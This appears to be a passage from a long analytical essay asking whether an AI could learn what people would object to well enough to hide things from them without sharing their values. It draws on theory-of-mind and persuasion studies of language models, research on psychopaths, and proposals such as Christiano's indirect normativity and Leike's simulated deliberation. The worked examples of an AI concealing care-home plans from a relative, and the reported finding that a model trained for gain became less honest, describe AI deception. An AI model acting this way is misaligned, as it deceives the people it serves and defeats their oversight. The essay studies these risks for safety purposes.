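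People's general attitudes don't show which particular facts they will mind. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 people looked at personal conclusions that a language model had drawn from their conversations. Their average comfort across 215 conclusions was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them rated their comfort with at least one conclusion at 2 or lower. Participants were least comfortable with conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising. One reacted sharply to a conclusion that linked their caregiving and coursework to how well they persevered under strain.

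### When it pays to keep quiet

A deceiver doesn't have to predict objections precisely. Suppose a man is selling a car whose heater works only on the highest setting. If he mentions this and the buyer objects, he loses £100 on the price. If he keeps quiet, he spends £3 on fuel to warm the car before the viewing, and there is a 5% chance that the buyer finds out later and costs him £200 in a dispute. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected cost of £13, so he only needs to know whether the chance of an objection is above 13% to tell which option is cheaper on average.

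Silence therefore costs him £3 + 0.05 × £200 = £13 on average. Mentioning the heater costs him £100 times the chance that the buyer objects, so silence is cheaper when that chance is above 13%. He only has to know whether each buyer is above or below 13%. He will keep quiet with a buyer who is 20% likely to object and with one who is certain to, so he gains nothing by telling them apart.

Suppose 30% of buyers would object, and he could find out which ones. He would mention the heater to the rest and keep quiet with the 30%, which would cut his average cost from £13 to £3.90. The cheaper silence is, the less this knowledge is worth:

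| Average cost of silence | Silence pays if the chance of objection is above | Value of knowing who would object |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 20% | £14.00 |
| £13 | 13% | £9.10 |
| £3 | 3% | £2.10 |
| £0 | 0% | £0 |

Someone who can hide everything without any drawback does not need to know what people would object to. They may still need to know what people believe and what would make those people check.

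The £13 is right only if every buyer who finds out will make trouble, including those who object only to the brother's hiding the heater. If only buyers who mind the heater itself would make trouble, silence costs £3 + (£10 × p), and the line falls to about 3%. So the brother also needs some idea of how people react to the concealment itself.

Hiding everything usually has a drawback, because people may take silence as a bad sign. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory of *persuasion games*, in which sellers choose which verifiable facts to show buyers. A standard argument in this field shows how silence can fail. Suppose five care homes have one, two, three, four and five nurses at night, and each can publish its number or keep quiet. If they all keep quiet, families will assume each has three, the average, so the homes with four and five do better to publish.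 Families will then assume that a silent home has two, so the home with three publishes, and the home with two soon follows. Only the home with one nurse stays silent, so families can infer its number.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. The senders only had to predict how receivers would respond, and didn't need to know why.

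### What hiding leaves out

Working out what to hide from someone requires knowing much less about their values than working out what would be good for them. Suppose Marta would object to her father's care home having only one care assistant at night, to him sharing a room, and to paying £200 a month more. To hide these plans from her, an AI only needs to know that she would object to each. But if the home had to carry out one of them, an AI trying to do right by her would also need to know which she would mind least.

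An AI acting on Marta's behalf would also need to know about things she wouldn't object to. If her father could have a room facing the garden or one facing the road, she might accept either. An AI concerned only with her objections would treat the two rooms alike, while one acting on her behalf would have to find out that her father likes to watch people go by.

Choosing what to show people can also require more knowledge than choosing what to hide. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that learn about each person's preferences and use them to decide what to disclose, and shows that both sides can benefit. If the home's letter to Marta has room for only one fact, the AI needs to know whether she cares more about the garden or the visiting doctor.

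However, an AI can work out a ranking from enough yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose it can predict whether Marta would still object to each plan if the home cut its monthly fees by £50, £100 and so on. If she would accept the night staffing for a £150 cut but wouldn't accept a shared room for less than £400, she minds the shared room more, and the AI knows by how much. An AI needs to know many such amounts if it adjusts its plans so that families will tolerate them if they find out, but it needs none if it simply stops families from finding out.

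### Whether language models know what people don't know

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states *theory of mind*. In their classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person being tested must say where Sally will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Michal Kosinski gave language models forty new stories of this kind, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

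It also describes how Tomer Ullman cast doubt on such results by making small changes to the stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so someone who reads the label will think it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognize that the person could now see the popcorn. Other researchers searched for stories that are difficult for models, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them was as low as 9%. But adults sometimes fail altered versions too, so it isn't clear how much these failures set models apart from people.

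Models may pass the tests by using a general ability to notice when a representation is out of date, rather than one specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found a group of components in Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Mostly the same components respond when an old photograph no longer matches a scene, or when a copied list in a computer program no longer matches the original. Adding the activity pattern from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs roughly as much as adding the pattern from the belief stories. This general ability may be enough for some deceptions. For example, the home's AI mainly has to notice that Marta's information about the night staff dates from September.

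*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on situations similar to the one with the brother's car. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Random guessing would be right half the time.

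| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

In the middle column, the wrong option was always what the person would do if they knew the hidden fact. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. The neighbour doesn't know the snake is there, but this is a good prediction of how he would react if he did. So the models' mistakes don't show that they are bad at predicting informed objections. They may have trouble setting aside what the person doesn't know, or favour the answer that mentions the danger. A deceiver with this fault might know which facts to hide, yet expect people to act as if they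 had already found out.

Reminding a model what a person knows often helps it predict what that person will do. When Gu and colleagues included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the person knew, its accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that a reminder raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 28.9% to 63.2%. An AI could presumably remind itself by keeping notes on who knows what. Keeping a secret for months might be harder. On a test where characters' mental states change from scene to scene, Llama scored 19.7%, and only 32.6% after seeing worked examples.

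### Hiding and revealing facts on purpose

*Position* (2024) argues that most theory-of-mind tests measure the wrong thing, because a model can predict a partner well in a simple game and still respond badly to that partner. Several newer tests therefore have models act on what other people believe.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models create particular beliefs in fictional characters by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base. False beliefs were harder to create than true ones, with odds of success about a sixth as high for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model has to keep someone from seeing anything that would reveal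 the truth to give them a false belief, while a true one only requires letting them see what happens. The characters never became suspicious or went to look for themselves, so the test was easier than deceiving Marta would be.

Models can also misjudge what others will infer. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tested them on a party game in which everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The others give hints to show each other that they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon. The models' hints let others infer considerably more than the models had intended.

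*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to the care home's problem. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target lacks four facts about the proposals and at first prefers C. If it learns all four, it will choose B, but if it learns only the right two, it will choose A. The persuader therefore has to predict what the target would choose after learning different sets of facts, and withhold the facts that would lead it to B.

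When the target was a program that followed its assigned values exactly, and the persuader could see those values and what the target already knew, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 65% of the time and human persuaders 22%. When the persuader had to find these things out by asking, o3's success fell to 6%, below the 10% the researchers allowed for chance, while people managed 29%. People asked more questions and disclosed fewer facts, an average of 2.5 compared with o3's 5.3. So o3 could often work out how the target would react to new facts if it was told what the target valued, but it was bad at finding out those values itself.

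This weakness mattered less when the targets were people playing the same role. Without seeing their values, o3 persuaded them 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won them over with rhetoric, or that people gave away more than the program did. They also caution that o3's failure with the program might reflect poor planning rather than a poor understanding of other minds. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

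None of these tests required a model to predict which facts a real person would object to. Researchers could test this by showing a model someone's conversations and asking it to pick out the conclusions that person would dislike, before the person saw any of them. They could then compare its picks with the person's own ratings, like those from the 18 people who saw what a model had concluded about them.

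Knowing exactly what someone will object to helps an AI only if it can exploit that knowledge. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of models bargain over goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, the worst price it would accept, and so knew which prices the other would object to. The informed side typically made misleading but technically true claims about its own limit, yet it usually got the worse deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and only the seller knew the other's limit, the buyer got 70% of the gains from trade. Uninformed models opened with offers beyond the other side's limit about two-thirds of the time, while informed models made softer offers and conceded more. When the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximize its own gains, it got better deals and became less honest.

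## Psychopaths and skilled manipulators as evidence

A con man who wants Marta's father's savings has much the same problem as the care home's AI. He has to know which stories will win the father's trust and what would make Marta go to the police if she found out, but he may not care how either of them feels. If people like him know what others value, then an agent can learn people's values without sharing them. Psychologists have tested people somewhat like him for decades, mostly in prisons.

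### Who counts as a psychopath

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness, and a lack of empathy and guilt. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong writes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopaths make up less than 1% of the general population, while Discover's *Into the Mind of a Psychopath* puts them at 15 to 20% of prisoners.

The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, by the psychologist Robert Hare. A clinician interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. Researchers usually call anyone who scores at least 30 out of 40 a psychopath, though the traits come in degrees. Some items cover charm, shallow emotions and lack of remorse, while others cover impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and living off other people. In studies of students and the general public, participants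 usually fill in a questionnaire about themselves instead.

Psychopathy is hard to study. Habitual lying is on the checklist used to measure it, so a high scorer may well lie to the researcher. A criminal past also raises the score, and researchers recruit mainly in prisons and secure hospitals. As a result, they seldom meet manipulators who have never been caught, and these may be the ones who understand other people best.

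### Telling moral rules from conventional ones

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared the condition to colour-blindness. He thought his patients could say the right words about good and evil, but that the words meant nothing to them.

The psychologist James Blair tested something close to this in 1995, using a task from research on children. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Someone who can't see what is special about harm should treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only if a rule forbids it.

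Blair's ten psychopaths did blur the distinction, but in the opposite direction, tending to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even with permission. Blair suggested that the men, who were inmates of a treatment facility, were trying to look reformed. If so, they knew that the staff valued respect for rules but misjudged how an ordinary law-abiding person would answer, since such a person would say the children could talk if they had permission. Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that only six of the ten failed the task, which is a small number to support a very influential conclusion.

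Eyal Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that removed the reason to exaggerate. They told the prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out those acts. Prisoners with high total psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest.

In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) objects that the new task changed the question. Blair had asked the men what they themselves thought was wrong, while the new task required them to predict what normal people would think. Telling them that half the acts belonged in each group made the task even easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores. This doesn't surprise Levy, because intelligent people can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words. Prisoners who scored high on the checklist's emotional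 items, such as lack of remorse, did somewhat worse.

Levy's objection matters a great deal for deciding whether psychopaths have moral beliefs. But an AI trying to keep people from objecting to its plan mainly needs to predict what they will call wrong, and the prisoners could do that, at least for familiar offences.

According to Sackris, every later attempt to reproduce Blair's result has failed. Levy sees partial support for Blair in Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam's 2010 study of adolescent offenders. Participants high in psychopathy could tell moral offences from conventional ones, but they couldn't reliably do so based on whether someone in authority allowed the act.

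### What psychopaths say about dilemmas

Other researchers have used cases where the right answer is less obvious. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopaths, using a threshold of 26 points for psychopathy, with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 men without convictions. The men answered 21 dilemmas. Some involved harming a person directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Others involved less direct harm, such as flipping a switch to send the train towards one person instead of five.

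All three groups were less willing to do harm with their own hands, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The psychopaths' cortisol, a stress hormone, hardly rose during a stressful test, so they seemed to have unusually flat emotions. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. The researchers asked "Would you do it?", which someone can answer without considering whether it would be right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) separated the two questions in a study of French students. Students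 with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several, but no more likely to judge the sacrifice acceptable.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples with 4,376 people who had answered dilemmas or ranked reasons for a moral decision. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. In a separate analysis of nine samples, they examined how relevant people considered the five concerns of moral foundations theory.

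| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice one person for several | 0.16 |
| Less principled or more self-interested moral reasoning | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Concern about harm | −0.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −0.17 |
| Concern about purity | −0.15 |
| Concern about authority | −0.14 |
| Concern about loyalty | −0.07 (could be chance) |

Even these small figures may be too high. In the seven unpublished samples from the main analysis, the correlation was only 0.03. The scoring is also debatable, since it treats killing one person to save five as a sign of a moral deficit, and many philosophers would defend doing so. A later review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues covered 25 years of research on clinically diagnosed psychopaths. Sackris reports that it found them about as capable of moral judgement as other people.

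Psychopaths may still have specific gaps in their moral understanding. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths judged accidental harms more permissible than non-psychopaths did. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling for the victim. When they separated physical harm from emotional distress, psychopathy did affect judgements about causing distress. They also quote a sex offender who knew that his victims were afraid but couldn't see why that was bad: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

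### Their own verdicts and other people's

Almost all of these studies asked people what *they* thought was wrong, but someone with odd moral views may still know what other people think is wrong. A 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, describes an experiment that tested this possibility. American online workers read a set of dilemmas, and some said whether they personally found the action acceptable, while others said whether society would.

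If people high in psychopathy give unusual answers only because they misunderstand society, their answers should be equally unusual whether they are asked for their own view or society's. If they understand society and merely disagree with it, only their answers about their own view should be unusual. The results suggested that both explanations were partly right. People high in psychopathy seem to know somewhat less than most people about how others judge things, but they also differ partly because they disagree with those judgments.

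### Reading feelings and beliefs

Psychopaths also seem to be somewhat worse than other people at recognizing emotions. Amy Dawel and colleagues (2012) pooled 26 studies in which people identified emotions from faces or voices, and found deficits in recognizing other emotions as well as fear and sadness.

Working out what someone thinks or feels is a different skill from feeling it with them. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a 2024 review, describes a study that measured both in 110 young adults. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Those with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a 2021 review, reports more mixed results. In several of the studies it covers, people with psychopathy answered questions about characters' feelings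 as well as other participants did, though in some of these studies they showed unusual brain activity while answering.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners as the men looked at pictures of injuries. When psychopaths imagined the injury happening to themselves, their brains responded much as other people's do. They could also follow the instruction to imagine it happening to someone else, but doing so didn't produce the usual response.

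Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) proposed that psychopaths can take another person's perspective on purpose but don't do it automatically. They showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. People asked how many dots they themselves can see usually answer more slowly if the figure would see a different number, apparently because they can't help registering its view. Prisoners high in psychopathy slowed down less. Other researchers have found a similar delay when an arrow replaces the figure, so the task may partly measure what catches people's attention.

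If Drayton and colleagues are right, a psychopath often doesn't know how someone will take a piece of news because he hasn't thought about it. He can work it out when he needs something from that person. He would therefore do well on tests, where he is asked directly, and worse in daily life.

Manipulators who aren't psychopaths may not be unusually good at reading people. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure *Machiavellianism*, a cynical readiness to use other people. Tünde Paal and Tamas Bereczkei (2007) found no relationship between Machiavellianism and how well people understood the thoughts of characters in stories. People may manipulate others because they are more willing to, not because they know more. Marta and her brother both know which lie would get their father into the car, but only her brother is willing to tell it.

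The success of human manipulators doesn't show that they have deep knowledge of their victims' values, although people often argue that it does. Ordinary knowledge may be enough for someone without scruples.

### Moral words in inverted commas

Cima and colleagues' claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care assumes that someone can fully know a thing is wrong without being moved by it. Many philosophers deny this. They hold that a psychopath who says murder is wrong is using "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning only that other people call it wrong.

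Michael Smith gave a well-known version of the argument in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He imagined someone blind from birth who wears a machine that lets her feel through her skin what kind of light a surface reflects. She can call tomatoes red as reliably as sighted people can, but it is at least doubtful whether she has the same concept of red. Smith thought that someone who reliably says which acts are right but is never moved to do them might likewise not be making real moral judgements.

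Jeanette Kennett and Shaun Nichols disagree about what psychopaths lack. Kennett thinks the failure is one of reason, because psychopaths can't see considerations as reasons that bind them regardless of what they want. Nichols took Blair's findings as evidence that moral judgement depends on emotion. He and Manuel Vargas later argued that people who can't appreciate others' suffering as a reason might still learn what morality requires in another way.

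Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist, who can learn exactly how a distant culture uses its moral words without believing any of it. He argues that nobody can know something they don't believe, so knowledge of how people talk isn't moral knowledge. His account implies that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them at all if researchers could take away every incentive to make a good impression.

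Sinnott-Armstrong, who took part in the 2012 study of prisoners, has since tried to measure what they believe without relying on what they say. He and his colleagues tested whether words such as "murder" automatically prompted a negative response in prisoners. The responses came in under a second, too fast to fake easily. Prisoners low in psychopathy reacted as expected. Those high in psychopathy reacted much less or not at all, though they responded normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that they can state moral rules but don't appreciate them.

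Together with the 2012 study, this suggests that people can sort acts much as others do without sharing the usual reaction to them. An AI with a purely instrumental motive would need something close to this ability. If the con man expects Marta to be outraged when he empties her father's account, his plans will be the same whether he thinks the theft is wrong or only that she calls it wrong.

The dispute matters to a predictor if lacking the emotional reaction leads to mistakes, and there are some signs that it does. The prisoners with the greatest emotional deficits were a little worse at sorting the acts, and psychopaths' answers seem to differ most from other people's when the harm is emotional. Ordinary people can use their own discomfort at an idea as evidence of how others will react. Someone without that discomfort needs other evidence, and will probably have the most trouble with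 cases he has never heard anyone discuss.

### How much carries over to AI

The safest inference is that a mind can know many of people's ordinary moral judgments without being moved by them. It is harder to say how many an AI would know, because only some of the differences between an AI and a psychopath would help the AI.

Psychopaths have a great deal in common with the people they deceive. A psychopathic con man has been ill, short of money, cheated and insulted, and he disliked it. To guess how a victim would feel about losing his savings, he can start from how he would feel about losing his own. He also grew up among people who told him off, praised him and cried in front of him. His own desires are a good guide to most of what he has to predict, and mislead him mainly about guilt and how people respond to others' distress. His success therefore shows that a mind can predict and manipulate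 people without feeling guilt or being moved by their distress, but not that it could do so without the other feelings he shares with them.

An AI that shared none of his desires would have no such template, which is the difficulty that Stich's comparison with ourselves raised earlier. It would also avoid the errors a template causes. The offender who found fear pleasant enough judged others by himself, as most people do, and reached a terrible conclusion. A system that learns only from evidence would repeatedly find that people will pay, beg and run to avoid being frightened.

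A language model learns about people from text. Sceptics say much the same about chatbots as Cleckley said about his patients, that they can repeat the words without understanding them. But a model has far more text to learn from than any patient had, and much of it describes what psychopaths fail to notice, such as how it feels to find out that a friend has been lying for years.

Text leaves out much of what people learn by living together, because they rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Many of Marta's reactions will never be written down. Levy's anthropologist can fall back on his own experience of being a son or growing old, but a language model can't. Training on text also makes some tests less informative. Any large model has probably read about the talking and hitting children in Blair's task, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how it would handle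 a new kind of offence.

The difference in attention may matter more. A psychopath seems to consider other people's feelings only when he has a use for them, so he can go through life without learning about the rest. A language model in training has to predict whatever text comes next, so it can't skip the parts about grief. Capability pressure will therefore give it knowledge of feelings that it has no present use for. Once it has a goal of its own, it might behave more like Drayton and colleagues' prisoners and work out Marta's feelings only when they affect its plans.

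Human manipulators also have a poor record over long periods, though they may be persuasive in short encounters. According to Discover, psychopathic prisoners are three times as likely as others to get released, and they get parole almost three times as fast. They seem to know what a parole board wants to hear. But when Stephen Hart and colleagues followed 231 released prisoners in the 1980s, 80% of the psychopaths had broken the terms of their release within three years, while 25% of the non-psychopaths were back in prison.

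Much of this failure probably comes from poor self-control rather than misunderstanding people. Impulsiveness is part of the diagnosis, and Levy adds that psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future. A man can rob a shop on impulse without misjudging the shopkeeper's values. An AI needn't be impulsive, so these figures are weak evidence that an AI manipulator would fail in the same way.

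A manipulator can also fail because people talk to each other. Marta's father mentions his new friend to her, she asks around, and a woman in the next town recognizes the story. Most con men plan to leave before this happens, so they have little need to predict what people will conclude once they have talked to each other and had time to think. An AI that thousands of families use can't leave in the same way, so it has more reason to predict this. None of these studies tested whether psychopaths can.

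## Predicting how people would deliberate about morality

People may change their minds about right and wrong when they talk to each other and have time to think. Marta may decide in spring that moving her father was a mistake, and a campaign by families like hers may lead to a law on night staffing. Predicting these changes seems to require deeper knowledge of people's values than selling to them or deceiving them does.

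### Moral argument as behaviour

The best argument that predicting people leads an AI to learn their deep values starts from the fact that moral deliberation is a kind of human behavior. People argue over dinner, change their minds, write philosophy books and reform laws. An AI can learn to predict all this from records, just as it learns to predict shopping. But habits are a poor guide to when people will change their minds, because someone who does so is breaking with a habit. To predict the change, the AI has to learn which considerations move people and how they weigh them against each other.

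An AI with such a model could predict moral discussions that people have not yet had. It could give the model a new fact or argument, predict how people would respond, add that response to the discussion and repeat. Astronomers similarly use the law of gravity to predict where a comet will be in a century. If this works, the AI could estimate idealized values by running the forecast for long enough under good conditions.

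History offers some support. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law shouldn't punish sex between men, because it harmed nobody. His contemporaries already cared about preventing harm, but nearly all of them would have rejected his conclusion, and he never published the essay. England and Wales began to decriminalize sex between men in 1967. A predictor that had learned how much weight people would come to give to harm might have predicted decriminalization long before public opinion changed. But we now know which of the many arguments made in 1785 won, and the predictor would have had to pick it out without that hindsight.

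People also change their minds because they are tired, because a friend has, or because the other side's speaker is more confident. A model that forecasts real deliberation has to include these influences. Forecasting *ideal* deliberation requires deciding which of them to remove, and people's behaviour doesn't settle that, just as it didn't settle whether Marta's brother was weak-willed or anxious. So the argument makes it more plausible that an AI could learn reflective judgement than that it could learn idealized values.

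### A goal defined by a long deliberation

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used this kind of forecast to define an AI's goal. *Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the proposal. Someone first collects very detailed data about a real person. The mathematically simplest system that would produce those data then serves as a virtual version of that person. The AI's goal is whatever the virtual person would report as his values if he had a great deal of computing power and could copy himself. Some copies could, for instance, study ethics while others looked for mistakes.

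The AI can act without running this simulation first. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection", and argues that an AI that is unsure of the result will act sensibly given its uncertainty. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the virtual person would approve of a plan, making it worth 10, and a 30% chance that he would condemn it, making it worth −50. The plan is worth 7 − 15 = −8 on average, so the AI rejects it. A rough forecast is enough to rule out many terrible plans, though it may also rule out some good ones.

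Christiano suggests it may be easier to define the value of actions than of whole worlds. People might have to think for a very long time, and become very different, to judge a whole possible future. To judge an action, the people imagined reflecting on it only have to be as wise as the AI, since a consequence the AI can't foresee won't affect its choice. *Superintelligence 21* also quotes a simpler design of his, in which an AI estimates how a human overseer would rate each action "if he considered it at length" and takes the one with the highest expected rating. This AI has to predict one person's reflective judgement about one action at a time.

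Christiano presented his 2012 proposal as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. One worry is that an AI that found no shortcut for predicting the virtual person might use enormous resources to simulate him. Another is that the answer may depend on whom the simulation copies and the conditions he thinks under.

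### Extending recorded deliberation

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested a version that someone could start building with existing language models. He wanted a better way to decide questions like what a chatbot should say about abortion, which technology companies mostly decided themselves. Some countries give hard questions to a *mini-public*, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study the question, discuss it and decide. But running a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems face millions of questions that involve values.

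Leike's plan was to record people from varied backgrounds as they discussed moral questions, with AI assistants looking up facts for them. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences that had shaped their views. Developers would then train a language model to imitate each participant, given what that person had written. Copies of the model with different backgrounds would discuss each new question and settle it by a vote or a negotiated compromise. For example, ChatGPT might have a button for objecting to a reply, and a simulated panel would decide on the objection within minutes.

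He considered several ways to check the simulation. Testing how well it predicts participants' exact words would mostly measure phrasing. Participants could also rate how well the model represented them. Comparing the decisions of simulated and real panels comes closest to measuring what matters, but it is also the most expensive check because it requires running real panels.

Leike warned that simulating people changing their minds was technically hard. Harder questions may also need better-educated participants, and he noted that people's values tend to change as they learn more and think more critically. He called the proposal a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but he meant it to represent the values people hold now. When those values changed, developers would record new discussions and retrain the model, so it would make moral progress no faster than people did. Leike's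 model therefore had to apply today's way of deliberating to more questions, whereas Christiano's had to predict conclusions nobody has reached yet.

### Predicting moral judgements

Both proposals require an AI that can at least predict people's present moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an early attempt, Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human judgements. Most of these judgements came from educated Americans doing paid online work, so Delphi learned mainly what people like them would say.

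Other researchers have used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from around the world decided whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models match people's preferences better. The improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size reduces the mismatch by roughly the same proportion. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' answers depend on the language of the question, and models tend to make the same choice almost every time on dilemmas that divide people.

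Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar exaggeration. Communication researcher Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues had two OpenAI models predict the average moral ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models rated good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. The correlation can be high despite such errors. If people rate three acts 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect.

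An AI with this fault could still tell which of two plans Marta would dislike more, but might wrongly expect her to refuse a plan she would only grumble about. The newer of the two models Grizzard tested, GPT-4o, is now well behind the best, so current models may be better calibrated.

Models also learn the inconsistencies in people's judgements. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced people's greater reluctance to do harm with their own hands, as in the footbridge dilemma. A model should copy this reluctance if the goal is to forecast what people will say. Forecasting what they would say after ideal reflection requires predicting whether the reluctance would survive, and philosophers still disagree about the footbridge after decades of thought.

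### Moral advice that people rate highly

Some language models write moral advice that people prefer to an expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times*' column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly. In another part of the research, people preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary participants.

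The ratings may partly reflect good writing. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* later attributed that advantage to the model's style. This objection applies less to the comparison with Appiah, who writes for a living, but a model could still have learned which tone readers trust.

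People rate the advice soon after reading it, so Dillion and colleagues' result suggests that GPT-4o had learned a good deal about what people approve of on first reading. To find out whether it had also learned what they would conclude after reflection, researchers could have the raters discuss each dilemma, hear the best objections to both pieces of advice and rate the advice again a month later. By then, some people may have followed the advice and have a better idea of whether it was good.

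### Predicting how discussion changes opinions

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in 2024, helped small groups deliberate. It collected members' written opinions, drafted statements that the group might agree on, and predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it. Many participants' views moved closer together. The participants did the reflecting themselves, so the system only had to predict their reactions to a draft.

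A harder test uses *deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to consider it. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Average opinions often change substantially.

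Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six language models simulate a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then discussed the question in groups of six. The table shows what share of those who had chosen a side wanted to resume construction.

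| | Before any information | After information on both sides | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
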